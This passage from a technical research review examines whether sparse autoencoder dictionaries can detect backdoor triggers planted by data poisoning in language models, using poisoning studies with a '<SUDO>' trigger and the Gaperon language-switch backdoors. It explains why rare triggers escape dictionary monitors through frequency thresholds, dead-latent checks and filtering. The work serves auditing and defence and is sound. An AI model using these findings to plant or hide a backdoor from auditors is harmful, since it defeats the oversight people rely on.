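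In a backdoored model, these explanations make opposite predictions about a dictionary trained on text without the trigger. The attacker has trained the model to respond reliably to the trigger, so the trigger's direction may be strong even though the dictionary's text does not contain the trigger. If the model's training data determined which features get latents, the dictionary could still have one for the trigger, but the allocation model rules that out. The experiments that changed only the dictionary's text also count against such a latent, since Kissane and colleagues lost their latent for refusal and Zhang and colleagues lost theirs for tench. Neither experiment involved a trigger, so a direct test has to hold a backdoored model fixed and vary the dictionary's text, as Antoun and colleagues did with Gaperon.

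### A backdoor planted with 250 documents

An auditor could try to get around this by training the dictionary on the suspect model's own pretraining data, including the poisoned documents. The trigger's frequency then depends on how many poisoned documents the attacker needed. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger `<SUDO>`, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

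The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack's success on a language model therefore depends on the number of poisoned documents. Under the allocation model, whether a dictionary gives the trigger a latent depends instead on the trigger's share of the text, which falls as the training set grows.

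The table applies the threshold of Templeton and colleagues to these models. It assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, as in the main experiments of Souly and colleagues. It also assumes that each poisoned document contains one trigger, counted as a single token, and that the dictionary was trained on a random sample of 8 billion tokens from the same data.

| Model size | Training tokens | Triggers per billion tokens | Triggers in the dictionary's 8 billion tokens | Alive latents needed for an even chance |
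|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 21 | 167 | 48 million |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 6.3 | 50 | 160 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.8 | 14 | 560 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.96 | 8 | 1 billion |

Eight billion tokens is a realistic sample size. According to Vafaii and colleagues, each of the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries they evaluated, which had 32,000 to 524,000 latents, was trained on that many. The 13-billion-parameter model's trigger would appear about eight times in such a sample. Even if all 524,000 latents in the largest dictionary were alive, a feature would have to occur about twice per million tokens to get a latent, which is roughly 2,000 times as often as the trigger occurs.

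Closing the gap by widening the dictionary would take a great deal of compute. Templeton and colleagues note that the compute needed to train a dictionary grows with the product of its width and the number of training steps. They also expect the training text to grow in proportion to the number of features, if a dictionary must see each feature some fixed number of times to learn it. Going from 12 million alive latents to a billion would therefore multiply the width by about 87 and the compute by 87 squared, or about 7,500. An attacker needs no more than 250 documents at any of these scales, so the required width keeps rising with the size of the model's training set while the attacker's work stays the same.

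Training dictionaries on less text makes a missed trigger more likely. BeFOND, a design by Vafaii and colleagues, refines its codes in repeated steps instead of using an encoder. After only 50 million training tokens, it was better than a *Gemma Scope* dictionary of the same width at detecting concepts with a single latent. That much text was enough for ordinary features, but a random sample of the same size from the poisoned data would have only about a one in twenty chance of containing the trigger.

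The payload takes up many more tokens than the trigger. Souly and colleagues count an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, or 420,000 in all, which is 1.6 per million for the 13-billion-parameter model. If some direction is active for as long as the model reads or writes gibberish, rather than only at the trigger, it could occur almost that often. The dictionary's sample would then contain up to 13,000 examples, and the threshold would be only about 620,000 alive latents. (The count includes the ordinary opening of each document, so the true number of examples would be slightly lower and the threshold slightly higher.) An auditor could plausibly get a latent for the gibberish state from a dictionary of ordinary size and still have none for the model's recognition of the trigger. The same holds for any backdoor with a brief trigger and a long payload.

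All of this assumes that the attacker poisoned the pretraining data and that the auditor can sample from it. Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors by fine-tuning, and found that the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. An auditor who trains a dictionary on web text would sample none of the poisoned fine-tuning examples, so the table's last column would have no finite entry.

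### Latents that go to common features

A billion alive latents would be enough only if the additional latents went to new features. Michaud and colleagues built their model to study one case where they might not. Some features, which researchers call feature manifolds, span more than one direction in a model's activation space. The days of the week, for instance, lie roughly on a circle, and years lie along a curve.

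A dictionary can span the plane of a circle with a few latents, or it can tile the circle with many latents that each fire on a short arc. Michaud and colleagues trained small ReLU dictionaries on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slowly as the number of latents rose into the dozens, because narrower arcs allow a closer fit with fewer latents active at once. If adding latents keeps reducing the loss slightly on a very common manifold, those reductions can exceed what a latent for a rare feature would achieve.

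To see when this happens, suppose that the loss on a feature with n latents is n^(−β), so that a small β means slow but long-lasting improvement. Suppose also that the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so that a large α means a steep drop from common to rare. Training then minimises

Σᵢ pᵢ nᵢ^(−β), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N

At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another cannot lower the loss, so one more latent must bring the same gain everywhere. The gain is β pᵢ nᵢ^(−(1+β)), and setting it equal for all features gives

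nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

If β is larger than α, the number of latents per feature falls slowly with rank, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the number of latents per feature falls so steeply that most latents go to a fixed group of common features at any width. The number of features with at least one latent then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents covers only about five times as many features.

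A single manifold is enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature is a manifold and all the others are single directions, with α = 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. The equal-gain condition gives a similar number for β = 0.05. The manifold's hundred-millionth latent still brings a gain of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in units of the manifold's frequency. In the same units, the ith feature has frequency i^(−1.5), which drops below that gain at about the 2.9 millionth feature. For features rarer than this, adding another latent to the manifold brings a larger gain than representing the feature.

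Michaud and colleagues doubt that real dictionaries are in this regime but leave the question open. They measured β by training dictionaries on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But a feature on a real manifold probably varies in strength as well as position, so the points fill a thick shell instead of a thin surface. When they added this variation, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, which corresponds to a very large β. They regard this as probably the strongest argument against the danger.

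Their estimates of α are much weaker. In two *Gemma Scope* dictionaries, the firing frequency of latents fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 on logarithmic axes, and they infer from this that α is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by the model's formula the slope equals −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative and put the dictionaries well within the harmless regime. The firing frequencies of latents may also be a poor guide to those of the underlying features.

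They also looked for tiling directly, expecting latents packed onto one manifold to have nearly parallel decoder directions. They found few such pairs in *Gemma Scope* dictionaries. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they inspected, the neighbour was always dead. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters, which may be left over from training that had begun to tile a manifold.

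This check may have missed most of the tiling, because latents on neighbouring stretches of a manifold need not have similar decoder directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* tested several ways of grouping latents that belong to the same manifold, using colours, days and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. Comparing decoder directions failed to separate the groups, but comparing which latents fire together or exclude one another worked well.

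The same work found that real dictionaries spread common manifolds over more latents than their dimension requires. Across five designs, reconstruction of a manifold kept improving well past that number. For the manifold of calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that fired on years with the same final digit and others that encoded the decade. The dictionaries differed in width by only a factor of two, so these results do not show that manifolds would take up most of the latents in a dictionary a thousand times wider, as they would if β were below α.

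Templeton and colleagues found that the rescaled curves for Claude 3 Sonnet roughly overlapped, which is some evidence that the additional latents did not mostly go to common manifolds. If they had, the frequency threshold would have fallen more slowly than one over the number of alive latents. With the exponent of 0.7 from the example and concept frequencies that follow Zipf's law, twelve times as many alive latents would have lowered the threshold by a factor of about 6 instead of 12, and the rescaled curves would have differed by a factor of two. Severe tiling is therefore unlikely up to 12 million alive latents, but these measurements don't rule it out at a billion.

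The sparsity penalty also affects how much width is wasted. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes training dictionaries of increasing width on very small networks whose task limited the number of meaningful features. With a moderate penalty, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary widened, but with a weak penalty it kept growing because the dictionary split single features into ever finer pieces.

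### What the extra latents represent

Comparing dictionaries of different widths gives a more direct view of where the extra latents go. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, did this for GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. For each latent in the 1,536-latent dictionary, they found the closest decoder direction in the 768-latent one. They called the latent novel if the cosine was 0.7 or less, which was true of 657 latents, or 43%. (Their summary puts the novel share at about 35%.)

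They then inserted the latents one at a time into the smaller dictionary. Of the 657 novel latents, 628 lowered the reconstruction error, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. Of the other 879 latents, 598 raised the error, because the smaller dictionary already represented that information and adding it again made the reconstruction overshoot. Adding all the novel latents together cut the error by almost 10%.

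One novel latent in the larger dictionary fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, fires on words like "suggest" and "note". On tokens where the "make sure" latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than usual, and the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. The phrase is common in English, so a dictionary with 768 latents can lack latents even for ordinary features.

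Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether such differences could come from randomness in training alone. Between dictionaries of the same width, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the 0.7 cutoff, so chance explains only a small part of the novelty. They found the same division between helpful and redundant latents when comparing two *Gemma Scope* dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, but with a cutoff of 0.4. They did not study dictionaries with millions of latents, and the cutoffs are matters of judgement.

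Many of the latents that are not novel are finer versions of old ones. For example, a latent for weekdays in the 768-latent dictionary was replaced by separate latents for individual days in the one with 49,152. Others combine several old latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active, so the sparsity penalty is lower even though the dictionary represents nothing new. To look for real cases, they trained a second dictionary on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent one. It explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four parts for each. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others.

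Merging two latents into one saves a penalty of λ only on tokens where both would have fired. If the combination occurs on a share p of the training tokens, the saving is pλ. The saving is therefore zero for a trigger made of familiar words that never occur together in the training text. The incentive to combine latents depends on frequency in the same way as the incentive to add new ones.

Redundant latents take up a good deal of a dictionary's width. Bussmann and Leask assembled a dictionary from the novel latents of successively wider dictionaries and retrained its decoder. With about 40,000 latents, it reconstructed activations better than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304. The comparison is not quite fair, because the assembled dictionary had many more latents active on each token.

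Other measures also improve little with width. Vafaii and colleagues widened two common variants of TopK dictionaries from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, training each dictionary on 50 million tokens, and single-latent concept detection improved by only about 0.6 percentage points. For rare features, a wider dictionary can be less reliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 grew from 3,072 to 12,288 latents, and the number of latents active per token also increased. Sensitivity, which is roughly how reliably a latent fires when its feature is present, fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare features and held steady for common ones.

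Vafaii and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on the artificial *SynthSAEBench* data, which contain 16,384 features. Even with enough latents for every feature, the standard designs detected the rarest quarter of features less well than BeFOND did. These features are still far more common than the trigger in the 13-billion-parameter model, for which there were eight examples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the benchmark's lowest base firing rate at one sample in 2,000, which gives about 100,000 examples in their usual training run of 200 million samples.

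## What do dead latents and slow learning do to rare features?

The allocation model assumes that training makes the best use of every latent. In practice, many latents stop firing, and others learn so slowly that training ends before they are accurate. Both problems matter most when the dictionary's training text contains a few triggers, as a sample of poisoned pretraining data might. Training could then produce a latent for the trigger, but that latent could easily stop firing or remain inaccurate.

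### How latents die

A latent learns only from tokens on which it fires. Suppose a latent with direction d fires on a token with activation f, and e is the reconstruction error on that token. With an L1 penalty, the loss changes with f at the rate

∂L/∂f = λ − 2 d·e

Training therefore strengthens the latent if the error extends further than λ/2 along d, and weakens it otherwise. A latent with a useless direction gets weaker each time it fires, until its score is below zero on every token. ReLU then outputs zero, so the latent's encoder and decoder weights get no gradient and the latent stops learning. A TopK dictionary has no penalty, but a latent whose score never ranks among the top k gets no gradient either.

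Wider dictionaries tend to have more dead latents. Templeton and colleagues defined a latent as dead if it did not fire on a sample of ten million tokens at the end of training. About 2% of the latents were dead in their 1-million-latent dictionary, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one. They expected better training procedures to reduce these shares.

A gentler procedure introduces the penalty gradually. A training recipe in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability reports, starts λ at zero and raises it to its final value over the first 5% of training. With this recipe, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, so Anthropic's researchers stopped using methods to revive them. But Templeton and colleagues used the recipe's default penalty weight of 5, and most of the latents in their widest dictionary still died.

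### Reviving dead latents

Resampling restarts a dead latent with new weights. Vafaii and colleagues used a version that aligns the new decoder direction with the reconstruction error on a training example, so the latent starts with something useful to represent. This version also clears the optimiser's running averages for that latent.

Gao and colleagues introduced a gentler method in 2024, an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents without replacing them. During training, they flag a latent as dead if it has not fired for ten million tokens. On each token, they take the flagged latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and use these to build a reconstruction ê of the main dictionary's error e. The full loss is

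L + α‖e − ê‖²

with α typically 1/32. The dead latents then have a gradient that draws them towards whatever the live latents are missing, and a latent that becomes useful can start to fire normally again. The extra term adds only about 10% to the computing cost.

Gao and colleagues combined this loss with an encoder initialized as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to the same direction it writes. Up to 90% of latents died in their tests without these measures. When they used both to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, only 7% were dead.

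A latent revived on ordinary text learns from the autoencoder's reconstruction errors on that text, so neither revival method can add a trigger direction that is missing from the text's activations.

### Rare or dead?

A latent that hasn't fired on ten million tokens may be useless, or it may represent something that did not occur in those tokens. If a latent fires on a share ρ of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the chance that it stays silent for n tokens is

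(1 − ρ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−ρn)

The table gives this chance for n = 10 million. The last column assumes that the latent has already learned the right direction before the first check, and that there are four separate checks, because Gao and colleagues resampled their baseline ReLU dictionaries four times during training. The frequencies of 21 per billion and about one per billion are those of the trigger in Souly and colleagues' 600-million- and 13-billion-parameter models, respectively.

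| How often the latent fires | Expected firings in 10 million tokens | Chance of being called dead | Chance of surviving four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million tokens | 10 | 0.005% | 99.98% |
| 2 in ten million | 2 | 13.5% | 56% |
| 1 in ten million | 1 | 37% | 16% |
| 21 in a billion | 0.21 | 81% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 99% | about 1 in 100 million |

The test works well for latents that fire at least once per million tokens, but it almost always mislabels a correct trigger latent as dead in the 13-billion-parameter model. It has a 43% chance of calling a working latent dead near the frequency threshold of Claude 3 Sonnet's widest dictionary, which is about one token in 12 million. Some of that dictionary's 22 million dead latents may therefore have been working latents for very rare concepts, though the number cannot be determined from the published shares.

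For their auxiliary loss, Gao and colleagues monitor latents continuously and flag any that goes more than ten million tokens without firing. A latent that fires on two tokens in ten million, on average, would fire about 1,600 times in 8 billion tokens. About 13.5% of the gaps between firings would be that long, so the monitor would flag the latent more than 200 times.

Firings that come in bursts make the problem worse. A latent for the gibberish payload in the 13-billion-parameter model could fire on an average of 1.6 tokens per million, which looks safe, but all of those tokens are in poisoned documents, and there is only about one such document per billion tokens. If the dictionary is trained on documents in order, a window of ten million tokens has about a 99% chance of missing them all. Shuffling the activations helps only if it spreads each document's tokens over many such windows.

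### What this does to a correct trigger latent

Resampling at the wrong moment erases a correct trigger latent by replacing its direction with one taken from the error on some other example. The latent then has to learn the trigger again from the occurrences that remain, and the 13-billion-parameter case has only about eight in total.

The auxiliary loss damages a trigger latent more slowly. Between triggers, a latent flagged as dead learns from the error on any ordinary token where its score is among the highest of the dead latents. Each step is small because of the factor 1/32, but there may be a billion tokens before the next trigger, so the latent's direction can drift a long way. Gao and colleagues point out that one firing per ten million tokens is, in a sense, the lowest frequency their method allows, though the small factor may permit lower ones. But the loss could also help a latent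 begin to learn the trigger, because the error on a triggered token contains the trigger direction and the best-matching dead latents learn from it.

A stricter rule called MinFire would leave almost no room for such a latent. Vafaii and colleagues tried it in a BatchTopK dictionary, a TopK dictionary that chooses the highest scores across a whole batch of inputs. MinFire keeps each latent's strongest positive activation in every batch of 1,024 examples. A latent for a one-in-a-billion trigger would therefore have to fire on ordinary text in nearly every batch, and would learn from that text. The team switched MinFire off for the last 10% of training, but by then the latent would probably represent something else.

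After training, researchers often discard latents that never fire in a test sample or fire below some frequency, to save memory or avoid labelling useless units. A latent that fires only on the backdoor trigger never fires in a sample without the trigger, so any such filter removes it. An auditor who wants to monitor live inputs should therefore keep the silent latents and raise an alert if one fires strongly.

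### Very rare latents are often faulty

Keeping every rare latent would also keep many useless ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries on a one-layer language model and found a separate cluster of latents that fired extremely rarely. These latents had oddly similar encoder directions, which might suggest that they all detect the same unidentified feature.

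A later analysis in Transformer Circuits Thread traced the similarity to the encoder's design. Those dictionaries subtracted the decoder's constant offset b from each activation before encoding it. Some of the language model's neurons were only weakly active, so after the subtraction they gave the encoder nearly the same nonzero input on every token. Every gradient step that weakens a latent reduces the latent's own offset and also moves its weights on these neurons toward values that make the constant input lower its score. Latents that training had repeatedly weakened therefore ended up with similar weights on these neurons, whatever they had started out representing.

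Not all dictionaries have this cluster. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of firing frequency in theirs followed a single smooth, roughly normal distribution. But they counted firings over only 15 million tokens, so they could not have measured frequencies much below one in ten million.

Artificial data let researchers check whether very rare latents are correct. In *SynthSAEBench*, every true feature has a base frequency of at least one sample in 2,000, so even the rarest occurs roughly 500 times in a million samples. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries that allowed few active latents, many latents fired so rarely that they appeared dead over a million samples. These latents were certainly faulty, because they missed nearly all occurrences of even the rarest feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that training had settled into a poor solution.

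Language models have no such lower limit on how often true features occur, so a very rare latent could be either faulty or correct. An encoder direction that closely matches those of hundreds of other rare latents suggests the fault that Anthropic's researchers described. Firing strength may also help tell the two apart, because a latent that has learned a strong feature should fire well above its threshold when that feature is present. Nobody appears to have tried either check on a trigger latent.

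### Why rare features take longer to learn

A latent that stays alive may still learn too slowly. Suppose a feature with direction d* is present at strength 1 on a share ρ of tokens, and a latent with decoder direction d fires on exactly those tokens. If the loss is half the squared error, its average over all tokens depends on d through ½ρ‖d − d*‖², and the gradient is

ρ(d − d*)

With a small learning rate η, a latent's distance from the correct direction after t steps is e^(−ηρt) times its initial value, where ρ is the feature's frequency. If a feature is half as common, its latent takes twice as long to reduce that distance by the same proportion, because each occurrence contributes only as much as it would for a common feature.

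Vafaii and colleagues (October 2026) proved a version of this for many overlapping features. Let E be the matrix whose entry for latents i and j is the average product of their activations. The latents are either on or off, so the diagonal entries of E are their firing frequencies ρᵢ. The decoder error shrinks in different directions at speeds proportional to the eigenvalues of E. The ratio of the slowest direction's learning time to the fastest's is therefore the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which is at least ρ_max/ρ_min.

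If the frequencies follow a power law, ρᵢ = c·i^(−α) for i from 1 to K, the bound becomes K^α. For 16,384 features and α = 1, the slowest direction takes at least 16,384 times as long as the fastest. If the fastest halves its error in 100 steps, the slowest takes more than 1.6 million steps to do the same. The default run in Anthropic's recipe is 200,000 steps.

Most dictionaries are trained with the Adam optimiser, which reduces the imbalance. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Near the correct dictionary, that size is proportional to √ρᵢ for feature i, so the feature's learning speed becomes proportional to ρᵢ/√ρᵢ = √ρᵢ. The ratio between the speeds of the fastest and slowest directions (the local condition number) is then at least K^(α/2), which is 128 in the same example. The slowest direction would need at least 12,800 steps to halve its error, which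 fits easily within an ordinary training run.

The result for Adam assumes that features switch on independently, that the correct activations are already known, and that Adam's estimates are fixed at the values they would have at the solution. These bounds describe only the decoder, and they understate the difficulty of real training, where the autoencoder must learn when a feature is present while also learning its direction.

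### Removing the frequency factor

The method of Vafaii and colleagues, BeFOND, removes the imbalance by rescaling the gradient with a Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how much the model's predicted distribution of activations changes when a parameter changes. A decoder direction that is rarely used affects few predictions, so its Fisher information is small. For the single latent above it is just ρ, and dividing the gradient by it gives

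ρ(d − d*) / ρ = d − d*

Rare and common features then improve at the same rate. When there are many latents, the same cancellation works with matrices. The plain gradient contains E, and multiplying by the inverse Fisher matrix removes it.

The cancellation is exact only under certain conditions. BeFOND calculates the probability that each latent is on for each input, and the theorem holds these probabilities fixed while the decoder changes. The Fisher matrix comes from the probabilities BeFOND assigned before it last processed the input, and the batch averages of their products must equal those of the final probabilities. If these averages differ by at most a proportion ε, learning in a suitably weighted measure is still at least 1 − ε times as fast as in the ideal case. E must also have no zero eigenvalues, so every latent needs some activity in the batch. The theorem covers one update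 at a time, but Vafaii and colleagues present better learning of rare features over a whole run as a hypothesis to test.

### Tests with known features

*SynthSAEBench* suits that test because it records every true direction and when each feature is present. Its activations have 768 dimensions and contain about 34 active features on average. Many features form trees, in which a specific feature can appear only when its more general parent is present.

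Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that standard dictionaries struggle even with these tidy data. They trained five designs with 4,096 latents each, a quarter as many as there were features. The best was the Matryoshka design, which requires nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own and so places general concepts in the earliest latents. Its latents reached an F1 score of about 0.88 as detectors of their best-matching features. Logistic regressions trained with labels scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect these features almost perfectly, but the dictionaries did not capture all of it.

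The table compares dictionaries that Vafaii and colleagues trained with 16,384 latents, one for every true feature. It shows how closely the learned directions matched the true ones (the average absolute cosine over one-to-one pairs), the average F1 score for the rarest quarter of features, and the number of latents that never activated on a million test samples. Matching Pursuit selects latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before selecting the next. The mean-field model refines its codes repeatedly, as BeFOND does, but learns its decoder with Adam. The rows marked "modified" are single runs with resampling or MinFire, a decaying learning rate and a different sparsity level. The other rows average three runs.

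| Dictionary | Direction match | F1 on rare features | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.483 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.583 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.651 | 0.524 | 149 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.784 | 0.726 | 570 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.813 | 0.824 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.952 | 0.3 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 0.812 | 0.585 | 504 |
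| JumpReLU, modified | 0.861 | 0.729 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.841 | 0.846 | 495 |

Making the unmodified JumpReLU dictionaries wider helped little. Half their latents were dead, whereas almost none were dead in dictionaries with 4,096 latents on the same kind of data. No feature was rarer than one in 2,000, so many latents can die even when features common enough to learn remain unlearned.

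The modified recipes raised Matryoshka's F1 on rare features from 0.405 to 0.846 without changing its basic design, which suggests that much of the problem was avoidable. Keeping latents alive was not enough by itself, since the ReLU dictionaries had few dead latents and still scored only 0.524. The modified recipes also changed several settings at once, so the gains cannot be credited to resampling or MinFire alone.

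BeFOND's lead also has more than one cause, because it infers its codes differently as well as learning differently. Vafaii and colleagues came closer to isolating the learning rule in a separate comparison, which kept the same style of inference but replaced the Fisher-scaled learning with ordinary gradients. After 100,000 updates, that version was still behind the full method at 1,000. They tuned the versions separately, so other settings differed too, but a gap this large is good evidence that the scaling matters.

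### Results on a language model

The evidence from Gemma 2 2B is weaker on rare features because it does not measure them directly. Vafaii and colleagues tested dictionaries for the model's layer 12 on 113 text-classification tasks, all for concepts common enough to have labelled examples. In dictionaries of 524,288 latents, a single latent classified on average 78.9% of texts correctly for BeFOND, 77.4% for Matryoshka and 77.35% for the best *Gemma Scope* dictionary. BeFOND reached the *Gemma Scope* score after about 6 million training tokens, whereas *Gemma Scope* used 8 billion.

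BeFOND's advantage depended on width and on the measure. At about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the best *Gemma Scope* dictionaries scored slightly higher than BeFOND, and when the classifier could use five latents instead of one, the methods scored nearly the same. BeFOND's gain was larger on RAVEL, an editing test of whether changing some latents alters one attribute of a subject without altering its others. At the largest width, BeFOND scored 0.827, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK and 0.756 for *Gemma Scope*.

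BeFOND also takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same number of tokens. An auditor looking for a rare trigger needs as many tokens as possible, so BeFOND may not be the better choice, even if it learns more from each token, because it can process only about a twelfth as many in the same time.

### A few occurrences, or none

Faster learning could help more with a trigger that occurs more often. Suppose the conditions of the theorem hold, a latent already fires on the trigger, and nothing disturbs the latent between occurrences. At a learning rate of 0.02, the highest that the full BeFOND method used in the synthetic runs, each batch that contains the trigger removes about 2% of the remaining error in the latent's direction. For the 600-million-parameter model, a sample of 8 billion tokens from the poisoned data of Souly and colleagues contains 167 triggers, which would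 remove about 96% of the error. Plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, with batches of 2,048 examples, would remove less than 0.2%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the sample contains only eight triggers, so BeFOND would remove 15% of the error and plain gradient descent less than 0.01%.

So with a few hundred examples, the scaling could determine whether the latent is useful, but eight examples are too few even in this favourable case. The assumption that nothing disturbs the latent is also doubtful. Almost all of the 3.9 million batches in such a sample would contain no trigger. If BeFOND gave the latent even a small probability of being on for ordinary tokens, the same scaling would quickly move it towards a direction that suits those tokens. Vafaii and colleagues did not test this, because even the rarest feature in their data appeared about once per batch.

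If the trigger never occurs in the training data, its direction never appears in the reconstruction error, so there is no useful gradient to scale. The theorem does not cover a latent that is never active, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. If the latent is slightly active on ordinary text, its gradient is not zero, but it comes entirely from that text. Better optimisation can help the dictionary learn more from each training example, but to learn the missing direction, it needs training text that makes the model produce that direction.

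## What happened when dictionaries were trained with and without the trigger?

In September 2026, Antoun and colleagues tested this directly by training dictionaries on the same backdoored models with different amounts of the trigger in the text.

### Two models and three training texts

The models, Gaperon-1B and Gaperon-8B, come from a family that Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) described in *Gaperon*. Each has two harmless backdoors. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the model continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. The developers planted each backdoor with 25,600 documents that begin in English and switch to the target language after the trigger. They spread these documents through pretraining so that the model saw each one once. The finished 8B model switched to French on 98.9% of triggered test texts and to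 German on 98.3%. The rates for the 1B model were 91.2% and 89.6%, respectively.

Antoun and colleagues trained dictionaries on three versions of one of the developers' later pretraining mixtures. Triggered examples make up about 0.02% of the unmodified version. They raised this to about 1% in the second version and removed all the triggers from the third. They trained each dictionary on 4 billion tokens, in contexts of 1,024 tokens.

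The main experiments on the 8B model used layers 15 and 26 of its 32, counting from zero. For each layer and training text, there were twelve JumpReLU dictionaries, covering every combination of three sites (the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output), two widths (32,768 and 131,072 latents) and two sparsity settings. The experiments also included Matryoshka dictionaries for comparison. A similar set of JumpReLU experiments used layers 8 and 12 of the 1B model, with widths from about 16,000 to 65,000 latents.

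### How they tested a latent

To find detectors, they appended the trigger to 5,000 English prompts and recorded which latents fired on its last token, where Kulumba and colleagues had found that the signal concentrates. The controls were 10,000 ordinary requests to translate into the target language and 100,000 examples from the pretraining mixture with the triggers removed. The translation requests help exclude latents that respond to any cue for French or German. They then scored each latent by its F1 in separating triggered prompts from controls.

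The ten latents with the highest F1 (above a minimum of 0.05) went on to two causal tests, each on 100 short English prompts. In the steering test, the prompts had no trigger, and the researchers added one latent's direction to the activation:

x′ = x + α m d

Here d is the latent's decoder direction, m is an estimate of the latent's highest activation on clean prompts, and α is 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. The score is the share of continuations that an automatic language classifier assigned to the target language.

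The ablation test used prompts that ended with the trigger. The researchers replaced the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured the switching rate, then set the ten latents to zero and measured it again. The drop is the first rate minus the second, and it is valid only if the first rate was at least 50%.

### Results on Gaperon-8B

The table gives the best result in each group of 8B dictionaries. The rows with triggers cover only JumpReLU dictionaries. Drops are in percentage points. A dash marks a figure that Antoun and colleagues did not report.

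| Trigger | Layer | Triggered examples | Best F1 | Median F1 | Best steering | Largest valid drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 15 | none | 0.82 | – | 91% | – |
| French | 15 | 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.324 | 95% | 38 |
| French | 15 | 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 89% | 79 |
| French | 26 | none | 0.17 | – | – | 36 |
| French | 26 | 0.02% | 0.296 | 0.130 | 5% | 6 |
| French | 26 | 1% | 0.868 | 0.129 | 28% | 6 |
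| German | 15 | none | 0.91 | – | 93% | – |
| German | 15 | 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.700 | 7% | 2 |
| German | 15 | 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% | 92 |
| German | 26 | none | – | – | – | 53 |
| German | 26 | 0.02% | 0.266 | 0.097 | 0% | 62 |
| German | 26 | 1% | 0.743 | 0.106 | 1% | 73 |

At layer 15, latents detected the trigger better when the dictionary's training text contained more triggers. With 1% triggered examples, even the median dictionary had a latent that separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. But dictionaries trained without the trigger also did well, with an F1 of 0.82 for French (on the attention output) and 0.91 for German (on the MLP output).

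Detection was much harder at layer 26, where median F1 stayed near 0.1 even with 1% triggered examples, so frequent exposure to the trigger does not guarantee a detector at every layer. The trigger-free dictionaries detected the French trigger very poorly there, but ablating their latents in the residual stream still cut French switching from 75% to 39% and German switching from 92% to 39%. The French reduction was larger than with either group of dictionaries that had seen the trigger.

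Each figure is the best result from any dictionary in its group, so the F1, steering rate and drop in one row can come from three different dictionaries. An auditor who trained only one dictionary should expect weaker results.

### Detectors and causal handles

The next table shows the results for each dictionary at layer 15 in the 1% condition. The last two columns give the switching rate on the plain reconstruction and after ablation. There is no ablation figure where the reconstruction failed the validity rule.

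| Site | Sparsity setting | Width | F1, French | F1, German | French switching | German switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1 | 32,768 | 0.351 | 0.905 | 97% → 98% | 96% → 95% |
| Attention | 1 | 131,072 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 98% → 99% | 94% → 95% |
| Attention | 5 | 32,768 | 0.368 | 1.000 | 98% → 96% | 95% → 96% |
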